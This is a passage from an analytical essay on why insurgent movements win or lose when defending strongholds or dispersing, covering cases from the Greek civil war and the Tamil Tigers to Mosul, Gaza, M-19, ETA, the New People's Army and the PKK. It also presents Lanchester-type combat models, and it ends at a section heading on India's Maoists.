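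The communists were also losing the support of Yugoslavia, which had trained and supplied them, because they had sided with Stalin in his quarrel with the Yugoslav leader, Tito. Wikipedia's *Operation Pyrsos* dates the end of Yugoslav help to February 1949, while the U.S. Naval Institute account has it continuing into the spring. Tito closed the border in July. By then the Greek government estimated that the communists had about 17,000 fighters left in the whole country.

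The final offensive lasted a month. On 1 August the army made a diversionary attack on Grammos, and on the 10th it bombarded Vitsi and attacked it from three directions. It broke through within three days and reached the Albanian border in five. Wikipedia gives 256 government casualties at Vitsi and 1,182 communist dead, with more than 1,000 wounded taken into Albania. On the night of 24 August the army attacked Grammos with heavy air and artillery support and sent one division down the border behind the defenders. Organised resistance ended on the morning of the 30th. Albania stopped helping as well, and most survivors went into exile in communist countries. The few hundred left in Greece were too scattered to restart the war.

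The U.S. Naval Institute account blames the change to regular warfare for the defeat. The government had needed about ten soldiers for every rebel when fighting scattered guerrillas, but fewer against a regular army. *The Communist Army of Greece, 1947-1949*, an American military study, also calls the change the Communist Party's worst military mistake, because it assumed wide popular support that the party lacked. But the guerrillas spread across the Peloponnese had lost months earlier, and almost as completely. Staying dispersed might have gained the northern units some time, but without villagers to feed them or a border to cross, they would probably still have been defeated.

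### The Tamil Tigers, 2006 to 2009

The Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam had fought since the early 1980s for a separate Tamil state in northern and eastern Sri Lanka. They had a navy as well as an army, and they used suicide bombers and child soldiers. When the government army advanced on Jaffna, the Tamils' main city, in the 1990s, the Tigers chose to give it up and later attacked the army's exposed bases behind the front. Those attacks were so successful that the government accepted a ceasefire in 2002, which left the Tigers governing much of the north and east.

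If the Tigers had followed the same method ten years later, they would probably have abandoned Kilinochchi, their administrative capital. *Perhaps We Can Eat Soup with a Knife* (Kaushal, 2018) explains why they didn't through prospect theory and the effects of the ceasefire. Once government troops had withdrawn, the Tigers had no nearby enemy to defeat, and the land they had been fighting over became theirs. Foreign governments then shut down their fundraising, and the Sri Lankan navy went after the large ships they used as floating arms depots. In 2004 their eastern commander, Colonel Karuna, defected. In Kaushal's reading, the Tigers' leader, Velupillai Prabhakaran, thought he was slowly losing everything and gambled on one decisive battle.

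The war resumed in July 2006, after the Tigers shut the sluice gates of a dam that supplied farmers downstream. The army cleared the east by July 2007, using intelligence from Karuna, and then turned north. It had recruited 36,000 men in 2006 alone. It advanced along several roads at once, so the Tigers could not tell where the main attack would come. It also sent teams of up to twelve men through the jungle to attack the Tigers' supply lines. The Tigers pulled their forces in behind long earth banks, where artillery and aircraft could hit them. Kaushal points out that the insurgents were now more static than the army, a reversal of their earlier roles.

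Kilinochchi fell on 2 January 2009 and Mullaitivu, the last town the Tigers held, on the 25th. The Tigers then retreated with some 330,000 civilians into a shrinking strip of the north-east coast. A panel appointed by the UN secretary-general reported in 2011 that government shelling had caused most of the civilian deaths, including in areas the government had declared safe, and that the Tigers had shot people who tried to leave. The panel thought as many as 40,000 civilians might have died in those months. UN staff had recorded 7,721 deaths by mid-May, and the government rejected the higher figure. The army killed Prabhakaran and most of his senior commanders in May, in the last days of the fighting.

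Kaushal has some evidence that the Tigers could have fought differently. They had taken about 70 per cent of their weapons from the Sri Lankan army, and a guerrilla war needs few of the heavy arms that the navy was intercepting. Prabhakaran had also promised Tamil donors abroad a "final war", and his aides said he hoped a single large victory would make the offensive politically impossible to continue. But the blockade and Karuna's defection damaged the Tigers as well as frightening Prabhakaran, and the two effects can't be separated using evidence from one war. Prabhakaran also had a simpler reason for confidence, since big battlefield victories had already brought him a ceasefire once.

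He later told his intelligence chief, according to an account that Kaushal cites, that more than 75 per cent of the Tigers' strength had gone into defending Kilinochchi and Mullaitivu. If that is right, he had little left for a return to guerrilla war.

### Grozny, lost twice

Chechnya, a small republic in the Caucasus, declared independence from Russia in 1991. Russian troops invaded in December 1994, and on New Year's Eve about 6,000 of them drove into Grozny, the capital, with tanks. They knew almost nothing about the defenders. *Welcome to Hell* (2025), an article on a military news site, describes infantry vehicles carrying few soldiers and maps without enough detail to find a street. The Chechens had also moved the street signs. Within a day they had wrecked most of a Russian brigade and a regiment.

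The Russians then brought up more troops, shelled and bombed the centre, and cleared it block by block. They took the presidential palace in mid-January but needed more than eight weeks to secure the city. Estimates of Russian deaths range from about 1,400 to 2,000, and there is no reliable figure for the Chechens. Sergei Kovalyov, Russia's human rights commissioner at the time, estimated that around 27,000 civilians died. Many were ethnic Russians who had no relatives in the villages to take them in.

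The Russians never closed the southern side of Grozny. *Welcome to Hell* notes that Chechen reinforcements kept arriving throughout the battle. The defenders left by the same roads when holding the city was no longer worth the losses, then went south to the mountains and fought as guerrillas. In August 1996 a force of perhaps 1,500 slipped back into Grozny and trapped a much larger Russian garrison in its posts. Moscow agreed to withdraw, and the separatists governed Chechnya for three years.

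In the second war, which began in 1999, the Russians surrounded Grozny before they attacked it. They bombed and shelled the city for weeks, sent in ground troops in December, and pulled them back to call in more fire whenever they met strong resistance. Oliker (2001), in *Russia's Chechen Wars 1994-2000*, found that Russian forces had become much better at several key tasks between the two battles, though they still neglected others. Russia officially reported that hundreds of its troops died in the city, and estimates of civilian deaths range from 5,000 to 8,000.

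At the end of January 2000, most of Grozny's remaining defenders broke out at night across a minefield and lost hundreds of men. AFCEA, an American military communications association, described Chechen forces as withdrawing from positions they could not defend to rugged country that suited them better. Grozny therefore fits poorly with a theory of leaders who cannot accept a loss, because the Chechens took a large risk by staying but eventually gave up the city twice.

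This time the rebels didn't get it back. Moscow put former rebels in charge of the republic and let their militias, who knew the guerrillas' villages and families, hunt them. The insurgency went on for about a decade without again threatening to take power.

### Islamic State at Mosul

Islamic State grew out of al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq, which American troops and Sunni tribesmen had nearly destroyed by 2010. Its remnants went underground and rebuilt during the civil war in Syria. In June 2014 they drove a much larger Iraqi garrison out of Mosul, the country's second-largest city, in five days. Their leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, then declared a caliphate, a state to which he said all Muslims owed obedience. The group soon ruled millions of people in Iraq and Syria.

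Islamic State's caliphate needed territory, and Mosul was the largest city it held. In what Spencer and Geroux (2021) call a paradox, the city may have had little military value to begin with, but Baghdadi's declaration of the caliphate gave it so much political value that Islamic State had to defend it and the Iraqi government had to retake it. The government left Mosul until last, which gave its troops time to gain experience in Tikrit, Ramadi and Fallujah but gave Islamic State more than two years to prepare.

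The attack on Mosul began on 16 October 2016. Over 100,000 soldiers, police, Kurdish fighters and militiamen advanced on between 3,000 and 12,000 defenders, with support from American and other aircraft. Militias isolated the city on 1 November by cutting the road west to Tal Afar, and air strikes broke the bridges over the Tigris that connected the city's eastern and western halves. The Iraqis had expected the battle to take three months, but after the first month of street fighting they held less than a third of the eastern half.

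In Mosul, Islamic State did not try to hold a continuous line. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Defeat by Annihilation* judged the city probably too big for a group of its size to keep a large army out. Alexander Mello and Michael Knights, cited in the Dupuy Institute's *Assessing The Battle For Eastern Mosul*, found that the group defended the rural outskirts poorly and the dense inner districts confidently. Small groups of fighters moved between buildings and counter-attacked constantly. They sent out 482 suicide vehicles during the battle, some with a drone overhead to guide the driver. When an Iraqi armoured column reached the Tigris in December without enough infantry, the defenders attacked its flanks and caused more than 100 casualties.

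The counter-attacks also depleted the defenders' forces. By late January 2017 the Iraqis held the east, and aircraft had destroyed the boats carrying the last fighters across the river. Iraqi troops began attacking the west in February and had surrounded it by 19 March, but they did not capture the Old City, with its narrow lanes and stone houses, until July. By then Islamic State was ordering children and civilians to fight, and Iraq's best troops, the Counter-Terrorism Service, had by some estimates lost half their strength.

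Spencer and Geroux report that as many as 8,200 Iraqi troops may have died, along with thousands of Islamic State fighters and about 10,000 civilians. They cite estimates that coalition bombs, shells and rockets killed between 2,300 and 3,200 of those civilians. One air strike on 17 March killed more than 200, after Islamic State had put snipers on buildings where families were trapped.

### Fallujah and Marawi

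American forces attacked Fallujah, an Iraqi city west of Baghdad, twice in 2004. In April they stopped after a few weeks because reports of civilian deaths had turned Iraqi politicians against the operation, and the insurgents kept the city until November. The Americans prepared the second attack more carefully, urging civilians to leave, surrounding the city and shutting off its power. Most residents and several of the insurgent leaders had left by the time the troops went in. The Americans won in about six weeks, but fighting in the rest of Iraq grew worse over the next two years.

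Militants loyal to Islamic State seized much of Marawi, a city in the southern Philippines, in May 2017 after a failed attempt to arrest one of their leaders. They used basements and thick concrete houses as bunkers, and the army needed five months of bombing and house-to-house fighting to remove them. The army killed both of their main leaders a week before the battle ended. The militants had almost no forces outside the city to continue the war at the same scale.

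The figures below are rough, and governments supplied many of the counts of dead insurgents.

| Fight | Defenders | Attackers | Length | Defenders killed | Attackers killed | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vitsi and Grammos, 1949 | Part of about 17,000 nationwide | Six divisions and commandos | One month | 1,182 at Vitsi | 256 casualties at Vitsi, including wounded | No separate count |
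| Tamil Tigers, 2006–09 | Perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 | Army of about 200,000 by 2009 | 34 months | 22,000 by the army's count | About 6,200 | Up to 40,000 in the last months |
| Grozny, 1994–95 | A few thousand | 6,000 at first, far more later | Over eight weeks | Unknown | 1,400 to 2,000 | About 27,000 |
| Grozny, 1999–2000 | A few thousand | Tens of thousands | About six weeks of ground assault | Unknown; hundreds in the breakout | Hundreds, officially | 5,000 to 8,000 |
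| Fallujah, November 2004 | Perhaps 3,000 | Over 10,000 | Six weeks | 1,200 to 2,000 | About 100 | About 800 |
| Mosul, 2016–17 | 3,000 to 12,000 | Over 100,000 | Nine months | Thousands | Up to 8,200 | About 10,000 |
| Marawi, 2017 | About 1,000 | Several thousand | Five months | Over 900 | About 165 | At least 87 |

Spencer and Geroux write that armies usually plan on three attackers for each defender. At Mosul there were between eight and 33 attackers for each defender. City defenders can therefore tie down many times their own number, as Lawrence's raiders did in Arabia, but unlike the raiders, they lose most of their force doing it.

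### Why Islamic State survived and the Tigers did not

Islamic State lost its last piece of territory, the Syrian village of Baghuz, in March 2019. Baghdadi died in an American raid that October. The group went back to operating as it had before 2014, in small cells that ambushed soldiers, murdered village leaders and extorted money in the deserts and hills of Iraq and Syria. In early 2025 UN monitors estimated that it still had 1,500 to 3,000 fighters in the two countries, but it governed nothing of importance there. The Tigers have carried out no significant attack in Sri Lanka since 2009, though some of their supporters abroad still campaign for a Tamil state.

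Both movements defended their capitals to the end, so that decision alone can't explain the difference. Islamic State never put most of its people into Mosul. It had fighters in other Iraqi towns, in Syria and in branches on other continents, and some had gone into hiding before the city fell. In 2016 its spokesman was preparing followers for a return to the desert and telling them that losing cities would not be defeat. The Tigers, by contrast, had three-quarters of their strength in the two places the army surrounded, if Prabhakaran's reported figure is right.

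The Tigers also had nowhere to go, because they were on an island whose coast the navy controlled, and India, the nearest foreign country, was unwilling to shelter them. The army confined the civilians who came out of the war zone to camps, screened them, and detained more than 11,000 suspected Tigers. It then stationed many troops across the north. Islamic State's survivors, by contrast, could cross between two badly governed countries or hide in the disputed land between Iraqi and Kurdish forces, where neither side patrolled much.

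Leadership also mattered, though probably less. Prabhakaran had spent years killing rivals and had no obvious successor, and most of his senior commanders died with him. Islamic State replaced Baghdadi within days, partly because enough of the organisation existed outside Mosul and Baghuz for a new leader to lead.

Two other movements in Harris's notes fit the same pattern. UNITA lost its headquarters towns in the Angolan highlands in 1999 and returned to guerrilla war, but the army kept pursuing it and killed its leader, Jonas Savimbi, in 2002. UNITA made peace within weeks. The Moro Islamic Liberation Front lost Camp Abubakar, its main base in Mindanao, in 2000. Its fighters dispersed among villages that supported them, and its leaders kept negotiating. In 2019 they took charge of the interim government of a new autonomous region. Losing the camp had not prevented the movement from gaining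 power in the sense used here, since it had by then settled for autonomy.

### Hamas's tunnels in Gaza

Hamas, the Palestinian Islamist movement that took control of the Gaza Strip in 2007, fortified the territory without committing its fighters to hold any particular part of it. Israeli officials have estimated that it dug between 560 and 720 kilometres of tunnels under an area about 40 kilometres long. The tunnels held command posts, weapons and workshops, and later the hostages whom Hamas and its allies took from Israel on 7 October 2023. When Israeli troops invaded that month, Hamas's units usually split into small groups, let the tanks pass, came up behind them to fire or plant a bomb, and went back underground. Hamas often returned to areas that Israeli troops had left.

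The tunnels gave Hamas much of what guerrillas elsewhere get from mountains or a friendly border, but they were not a safe haven, because Israeli troops could enter, flood or blow up any section they found. Hamas also could scatter only within Gaza.

Assessments of the result differ according to what people measure. In September 2024 Israel's defence minister, Yoav Gallant, said that Hamas no longer existed as a military formation in Gaza. Israel had by then broken up most of Hamas's battalions, and it killed the group's leader, Yahya Sinwar, the next month. In January 2025 the US secretary of state, Antony Blinken, said that Hamas had recruited almost as many new fighters as it had lost. Both statements could be true, since new recruits can make up the numbers without restoring trained units. In October 2025 Gallant's successor, Israel Katz, said that about 60 per cent of the tunnels still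 existed after two years of war.

The ceasefire of that month left Israeli troops in a little over half of Gaza. Within days, Hamas's police and gunmen reappeared on the streets in the rest of the territory. By then Gaza's health ministry, which does not separate civilians from fighters, had counted more than 67,000 dead. The tunnels had helped Hamas survive for two years against an army with complete control of the air. No garrison of comparable size managed this above ground. The tunnels did not protect the people living above them, and Hamas governed less territory after the war than before it.

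### When a losing defence was worth it

Delay was the most reliable benefit of defending a base or city. Mosul held out for three times as long as the Iraqi government expected, and about 1,000 militants kept an army fighting in Marawi for five months. But delay helps only a movement that can use the time. The Viet Minh could use a pause to bring up more shells. Islamic State had no ally coming to help, and each month in Mosul it lost fighters it could not replace while the Iraqis trained more.

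Defenders can also hope to do more damage than the attacker will accept. In Mosul they inflicted very heavy losses on Iraq's best troops, and Spencer and Geroux report that the battle ran American stocks of precision weapons dangerously low. Iraq kept fighting because Mosul was its own second-largest city. Russia's losses at Grozny in 1995 had a greater political effect, because many Russians had never seen the point of the war and their government could end it by withdrawing. By 1999, after an invasion of neighbouring Dagestan and a series of apartment bombings that Moscow blamed on Chechens, the Russian public was willing to accept another battle for the city.

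Prestige is harder to value. If Baghdadi had left Mosul without a fight, he would have struggled to keep calling himself a caliph, and he attracted recruits and money largely because of that claim. A government that holds no town also has trouble getting recognition, as the Greek communists found. But a capital famous enough to attract supporters also attracts the enemy's main army, and Islamic State faced the largest force Iraq and its allies could assemble.

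Defenders' most common false hope has been outside intervention, though political pressure did stop the first American attack on Fallujah. The Tigers seem to have expected something similar in 2009, as civilian deaths mounted on the beach and foreign governments called for a truce. Sri Lanka, which was days from winning and had diplomatic support from China and others, ignored the calls. By keeping civilians in the line of fire, the Tigers strengthened the case for a ceasefire but also greatly increased the number of dead.

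Of the defences described here, the Chechens' stand in Grozny in 1994–95 was the most worthwhile. They inflicted most of the damage in the first few days, when the Russians were disorganised, and kept a road open so they could retreat once that advantage ended. They were also fighting an opponent that could accept withdrawing. In 1999 they defended the city with much the same skill, but the Russians closed the roads first, and the Chechens had to escape through a minefield.

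## How dispersed movements survive for decades

After some Chechens escaped Grozny and some Islamic State fighters left Mosul before it fell, the armies fighting them had to find them first. A movement that is hard to find can last for years even if it would lose an open battle in days. Military mathematicians have tried to calculate how much protection hiding gives.

### What hiding is worth

In 1916 the English engineer Frederick Lanchester wrote two equations for a battle in which everyone can see and aim at the enemy. G is the number of government troops still fighting and R the number of rebels. Each rebel puts an average of a soldiers out of action per day, and each soldier puts c rebels out of action:

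dG/dt = −aR and dR/dt = −cG

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives c(G₀² − G²) = a(R₀² − R²), where G₀ and R₀ are the starting numbers. Doubling an army's size therefore helps it as much as quadrupling its kill rate. In *Lanchester Models for Irregular Warfare*, a review of such models, Kress (2020) notes that this "square law" supports the old military advice to concentrate forces.

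Suppose 1,000 soldiers fight 100 rebels, and a and c are both 0.01, so the two sides shoot equally well. The last rebel falls after about ten days. The government then has √(1,000² − 100²) ≈ 995 soldiers left, so it has lost about five.

Deitchman (1962), in *A Lanchester Model of Guerrilla Warfare*, adapted the equations to rebels who hide. Guerrillas in an ambush can still aim at the soldiers, but the soldiers can only fire into the area where they think the guerrillas are. The fewer guerrillas there are in that area, the fewer the soldiers hit. The second equation becomes:

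dR/dt = −bGR

The rebels now win if aR₀ is greater than bG₀²/2. With the same numbers as before, aR₀ is 1 and bG₀²/2 is 500,000b, so they win if b is below 0.000002. The value of b depends on how much the soldiers fire and how large an area they have to cover. If the soldiers have no idea where in the area the rebels are, doubling the area halves b.

At b = 0.000002, with all 100 rebels at large, each soldier hits 0.0002 rebels a day. That is one-fiftieth of the rate in the open, so hiding has to be very effective to make up for being outnumbered ten to one.

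| The 100 rebels | Outcome | Soldiers lost | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the open, c = 0.01 | No rebels left | About 5 | 10 days |
| Hidden, b = 0.00001 | One rebel left | About 105 | 500 days |
| Hidden, b = 0.000001 | 50 rebels left, no soldiers | 1,000 | Over four years |

The middle case is the most realistic, because no government would fight to its last soldier without sending replacements. The rebels are losing, but fifty times more slowly than in the open. The soldiers need about 246 days to hit the first 90 rebels and slightly longer to hit the next nine. Once ten rebels are left, they lose fewer than three a month, so three new recruits a month would keep them going indefinitely.

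The rebels lose this protection as soon as they try to hold ground. If the hundred stop to defend a village, the soldiers can aim at them again, and the rebels would once more last ten days. Thick walls would help, as they did in Mosul, but the walls would have to cut each soldier's kill rate a hundredfold for the defenders to match the attackers.

Kress describes how a narrow mountain pass favours defenders much more, because all of them can fire at the head of the attacking column while only the leading attacker can fire back. With the kill rates used here, 100 defenders could match 5,000 attackers. But this works only if the attackers have no aircraft, no artillery and no way round, and the Greek army at Grammos had all three.

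### Information and firepower

Deitchman's equations leave out civilians. Kress and Roberto Szechtman added them in a later model, which Kress summarises. In this model, the government aims a share m of its fire at rebels it has identified, and the rest hits people at random. Each civilian casualty angers other civilians, q of whom join the rebels.

When the rebels are a tiny part of the population, nearly all the random fire hits civilians. If one person joins the rebels for every four civilian casualties, the recruitment rate, q, is 0.25. If the government identifies its targets 15 per cent of the time, so that m is 0.15, then of every 100 people it hits, 15 are rebels and 85 are civilians, whose deaths and injuries bring in about 21 recruits, and the movement grows. At 20 per cent, losses and recruits are equal. In general, the government cannot wipe out the rebels if m is at or below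 q/(1 + q). Sending more troops doesn't change this, because they hit more rebels and more civilians in the same proportion.

On this account, information matters more than firepower. But in a simpler model without recruits, Kress finds that a small increase in the kill rate is worth more than the same proportional increase in information. If the government can see only a tenth of the rebels, it needs a kill rate about 65 per cent higher than if it could see them all. If it can see half, the increase needed is less than 25 per cent. This model may understate the value of information, because it assumes that at the start soldiers hit hidden rebels as easily as visible ones.

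The case for information therefore depends heavily on how many recruits stray fire produces, which surely varies between wars. With q at 0.25 and m at 0.1, the model with recruits implies that the rebels could end up as a ninth of the whole population, which is implausible and far more than any movement described here, so the model's threshold is more useful than its forecasts. Kress also allows that a state can destroy the rebels if it keeps adding troops as they grow, but with enormous harm to the civilians around them. Sri Lanka came close to doing this in 2009.

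The accuracy of an army's fire matters more to civilians than its volume. In *Modeling Civilian and Militant Casualties in Asymmetric Wars*, Kress and MacKay (2025) find that the ratio of civilian to militant deaths at any moment doesn't depend on how heavily the army fires. For Gaza, they assume that militants make up at most 2 per cent of the population and guess that a third of Israeli fire was accurately aimed. On those figures, killing every militant would also kill about 4 per cent of the civilians, and each extra percentage point of accurate fire would reduce civilian deaths by about 4.5 per cent. Kress and MacKay call their data highly uncertain.

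Much of the information about rebels comes from people who live near them. An American veteran wrote in War on the Rocks, a defence website, that during his first deployment to Afghanistan, villagers could pass on a tip only by walking up to the base's gate in daylight. His unit took on development projects but got little help in return. On his second deployment, his unit concentrated on collecting information, and tips led it to insurgent financiers and forgers.

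### When to attack a stronghold

Kaplan, Kress and Szechtman (2009) use the same family of models in *Confronting Entrenched Insurgents* to work out when a government should attack rebel strongholds. They assume that rebels left alone will kill civilians on the government's side, and that the government wants to minimize its combined civilian and military deaths.

Suppose a government needs 600 soldiers to overcome a stronghold whose fighters would otherwise kill 200 civilians. If it sends just over 600, it wins but loses nearly all of them. If it sends 1,000, √(1,000² − 600²), or 800, survive, so it loses 200 soldiers to save 200 civilians. The attack reduces total deaths only if the government sends more than 1,000. If the rebels would kill more than 600 civilians, the government should attack as soon as it has enough troops to win.

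The government may do better to leave some strongholds alone even if it could defeat them. For example, an army of 3,000 soldiers might face many strongholds, each of which takes 600 soldiers to defeat and threatens 800 civilians. The army could barely defeat five, and it would lose almost all its soldiers. It would do better to attack four with 750 soldiers each, because the extra troops at each stronghold would reduce its losses.

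Kaplan and colleagues then assume that the rebels anticipate the attack. If the government knows exactly where the rebels are, they do best to gather in one stronghold, which the government attacks only if it expects few enough casualties. If the government's information is imperfect, the rebels usually do best to spread out so that the government needs as many soldiers as possible to beat them all.

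For example, the 100 hidden rebels in the table's middle row can hold off about 450 soldiers if they stay together. If they split into four groups of 25, the government needs about 225 soldiers for each group, or 900 in total. If they split into 25 cells of four, it needs about 2,240. These totals assume that the government has to fight every group at once with separate troops. A police force that can arrest one cell and then use the same officers against the next needs far fewer people. Dispersed rebels therefore have to prevent one captured cell from leading the police to another.

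If the government also cares about casualties among civilians on the rebels' side, the rebels have a strong incentive to live among those civilians. That can stop the government from attacking while the rebels continue to attack its own citizens.

### Cells and silence

A cell is a small group whose members know each other but few other people in the movement. If 300 people belong to one open organisation, a member who talks under interrogation may be able to name 299 others. If they are split into 60 cells of five, he can name four, plus perhaps one contact outside the cell. Each cell needs its own money, weapons and hiding places so it can keep working when that contact disappears. This structure gives leaders less control over what the cells do.

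Organising in cells limits how many members any one member can betray, but neighbours can still inform on them. If 1,000 villagers know where a band sleeps, and each independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of telling the police in a given month, the band has only about a 37 per cent chance of getting through that month without a tip. It therefore needs nearly everyone to keep quiet, or very few people to know. People may keep quiet because they support the movement, have relatives in it, or fear being killed as informers.

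Residents do sometimes report guerrillas. In July 2026 residents of Oriental Mindoro, in the central Philippines, reported an armed group, and soldiers found about ten suspected members of the New People's Army. The soldiers killed two and captured one, and the others fled, according to Xinhua's *2 suspected anti-gov't armed members killed in clashes with troops* (2026).

Refuges, replaceable leaders and low costs also help a movement last. In a safe haven, b is close to zero. A movement with several trained deputies can lose its leader without falling apart. A movement can also shrink to a few dozen people after a bad year and keep going, while a garrison cannot hold out with too few soldiers to guard its walls. A small cell needs little more than food, rent and some weapons, but the incumbent must pay for troops wherever the cell might appear. Ranjan (2026), in *Explained*, reports that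 the Indian government has never compiled a single figure for what it spent fighting the Maoists.

### How M-19 found support in cities

Former members of FARC, Colombia's largest rural guerrilla army, founded M-19 with supporters of a populist party who believed the 1970 presidential election had been stolen. M-19 operated largely in cities, where the police were strongest. One of its commanders, Antonio Navarro Wolff, called the jungle "the best place to survive but the worst to triumph".

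O'Connor (2023), in *Clandestinity and insurgent consolidation*, describes how the group hid from 1974 until 1990. Many members kept their jobs and families, among them teachers, university deans, bank officials and a police captain. They met in cafés under false names and in partial disguise. One woman straightened her hair, put on glasses and wore trousers instead of skirts. Members the police had identified were "burned" and had to move between safe houses or join the group's rural fighters.

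These precautions had limits. Many recruits came from the same university and school circles, so they sometimes found people they already knew at secret meetings. Secrecy also kept supporters out, because nobody could join without knowing a member. In November 1977 the leadership told members to make more contact with the public. An internal message from that year complained that many had dropped their security measures in the process.

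In Bogotá, M-19 built support without controlling any neighbourhood. Its members hijacked milk trucks and handed out the milk in poor districts. They intervened in strikes, and in 1976 they kidnapped and killed José Raquel Mercado, a union leader whom they accused of betraying workers. Their most lasting work was helping rural migrants who were occupying land at the edge of the city. M-19 members helped them choose plots, resist the police and campaign for water and schools. Much of this work was unarmed, though residents knew the group had guns.

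Exposed M-19 members moved each day between families who supported the group, instead of hiding alone in rented flats. A former urban fighter told O'Connor that the families were proud to have them. Most of the fifteen people O'Connor interviewed in 2018 had belonged to the movement, so the interviews are better evidence of how it operated than of how residents felt about it. Residents of the housing settlements also wanted land and water, which they could accept from M-19 without supporting its war.

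In Cali, M-19 sometimes ran what O'Connor calls a form of parallel urban administration. The city is next to the Andes, so members could escape to the mountains when the police closed in. M-19 was mainly an urban movement, but from 1977 it also fought in the countryside. In parts of the south it patrolled openly and ran courts, which gave it some territory to retreat to.

The city remained more dangerous. "In the city we died easier," one commander said. In 1985 police in Bogotá surrounded eleven M-19 members who were trying to distribute milk and killed them all, some apparently after they had surrendered. M-19 gave up its weapons in 1990 and became a political party. It had built a following and survived for sixteen years, but it never came close to taking the capital by force.

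### Four movements that lasted

ETA in Spain, the New People's Army in the Philippines, the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) in Turkey and India's Maoists all lasted longer. Estimates of their peak strength are rough because all four hid their numbers.

| Movement | Years of armed activity | Peak strength | What it held | What it won | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETA | 1968–2011 | A few hundred active members | No territory; a refuge in France | No independence | Dissolved in 2018 |
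| New People's Army | Since 1969 | About 25,000 in the 1980s | Rural zones and forest camps | No national power | Small and still fighting |
| PKK | 1984–2025, with ceasefires | Perhaps 10,000 to 15,000 in the early 1990s | Mountain bases, mostly in Iraq | No Kurdish state | Disbanding |
| India's Maoists | Since 1967, with a near-collapse in the 1970s | Perhaps 10,000 to 20,000 in the 2000s | Forest bases in central India | No national power | Scattered remnants |

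#### ETA

Basque students founded ETA in 1959, under Francisco Franco's dictatorship, to seek an independent state made up of the Basque provinces of Spain and France. The group never tried to hold a town. It killed more than 800 people, most of them after Franco's death in 1975.

ETA worked through small cells. Members the police had not identified lived at home and went to work, much as M-19's did. Those the police knew about depended on the organisation for money and often lived across the border in France. France long treated many of them as political refugees, so ETA's leaders could plan attacks, store weapons and train recruits a short drive from Spain.

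France began to extradite ETA suspects in 1984. Around the same time, death squads linked to the Spanish state killed 27 people, mostly in France, some of whom had nothing to do with ETA. The killings created a grievance that helped the group recruit for years, much as the model with recruits would predict. Ordinary police work did ETA more damage than the death squads did. In 1992 French police caught its three top leaders in one house at Bidart. ETA replaced them and continued to kill until 2010, but by then the police were arresting new military chiefs almost as fast as it could appoint them, one of them within weeks of taking over.

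Basques also found it easier to oppose ETA publicly. In 1997 its members kidnapped and murdered Miguel Ángel Blanco, a young town councillor, and millions marched in protest. ETA announced the end of its armed campaign in 2011, gave up its weapons in 2017 and dissolved the next year.

Moderate nationalists, not ETA, negotiated the 1979 autonomy deal that gave the Basque Country its own parliament, police and tax system. ETA rejected the deal and killed more people in 1980 than in any other year. Its violence may have made Madrid more willing to negotiate with the moderates, but ETA did not win the independence it was fighting for.

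#### The New People's Army

The Communist Party of the Philippines created the New People's Army in 1969 with about 60 fighters. In the early 1970s it tried twice to bring in weapons from China by sea, and failed both times. With no land border and no friendly country nearby, the rebels had to rely on captured guns and on money they collected from villagers, plantations and mines.

Jose Maria Sison, who founded the Communist Party of the Philippines, planned its war around the country's islands and mountains. The leadership would set policy, but the units on each island would feed themselves and choose their own fights. The army would have to search many mountain ranges at once, and a rebel defeat on one island need not affect the others. The rebels kept camps in the forests and ran courts and village committees, but they normally left when a large force arrived.

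The communist rebels in the Philippines grew quickly under the dictatorship of Ferdinand Marcos. In 1986, however, their party boycotted the election that led to his fall, and a mostly peaceful uprising in Manila removed him without the party. The rebels also weakened themselves during the 1980s by torturing and killing hundreds of their own members on suspicion of spying, which probably drove away many more. The party split in the early 1990s.

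Sison spent his last 35 years in the Netherlands and died there in 2022. That safe haven protected him and the party's negotiators but not fighters in Mindanao. Philippine troops have killed several senior commanders since 2020.

Surrenders account for most of the rebels' recent losses. Xinhua's *Philippine military kills 72 domestic rebels in first eight months* (2026) gives the armed forces' count for 2025 as 1,798 surrendered, 93 arrested and 127 killed. From January to 13 August 2026, the count was 935 surrendered, 38 arrested and 72 killed, and troops also captured 38 camps. The totals include supporters, so they can't be used to work out how many fighters remain. The government doesn't yet treat the war as over. In November 2026 the national police chief promised to stop communist groups from regaining ground in remote communities (Villamente, 2026, *PNP vows sustained campaign against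 communist groups*).

#### The PKK

Abdullah Öcalan and other Kurdish activists founded the PKK in 1978 and began their war against Turkey in 1984. The conflict has killed more than 40,000 people. For its first fourteen years of fighting, the PKK had a safe haven in Syria and in Lebanon's Bekaa valley, which Syrian troops controlled. It also built bases in the mountains of northern Iraq, where Turkish aircraft and troops could attack it but struggled to stay.

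In 1998 Turkey threatened Syria with war, and Syria made the PKK's leader, Abdullah Öcalan, leave. Turkish agents captured him in Kenya the next year. The PKK had built its whole organisation around him, yet it survived. Its other commanders were safe in Iraq, and he remained its leader from prison. The PKK stopped fighting for several years, then started again in 2004.

The PKK also changed what it was fighting for. In *The Stateless and the State-like*, an essay sympathetic to the movement, Sunca explains that the PKK first wanted a greater Kurdistan. To get one it would have had to defeat Turkey, which had NATO's second-largest army, then take on Iran, Iraq and Syria. In the 1990s and 2000s it gave up on a state in favour of local self-rule through assemblies and let Kurds in each country organise in their own way. From 2012 a Syrian party that followed Öcalan's ideas governed Rojava,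 in northern Syria, for over a decade. This gave Syrian Kurds real power, but it came from the collapse of Syrian government control there and did not give the PKK power in Turkey.

The PKK's attempt to hold ground in Turkey failed. In 2015 and 2016 young militants dug trenches and built barricades in Cizre, Nusaybin and the old centre of Diyarbakır. The army surrounded, shelled and cleared these districts. Much of the housing was destroyed, and the fighting moved back to the countryside.

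In May 2025 the PKK announced that it would disarm and disband, after Öcalan called for an end to the armed struggle. Turkey's parliament approved a law on the process in August 2026 by 468 votes to 88. Xinhua's *Turkish parliament passes landmark legal framework for PKK disarmament* (2026) reports that lower-ranking members who took no part in killings or other serious crimes could return from Iraq, but that the law excludes Öcalan and other senior leaders.

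Turkey's law on PKK disarmament came into force on 18 August. Its measures apply only after Turkish security agencies find that the PKK has ceased to exist and handed over all its weapons, and the National Security Council confirms their finding, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye enacts legal framework for PKK disarmament* (2026). On 28 October the speaker of parliament said that work under the law had begun, but parliament still had to set up the committee that would monitor the disarmament, Hürriyet Daily News' *Parliament to form panel to monitor PKK disarmament* reports. Individual members therefore have to trust that Turkey will confirm the disarmament after they have given up their guns.

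#### India's Maoists

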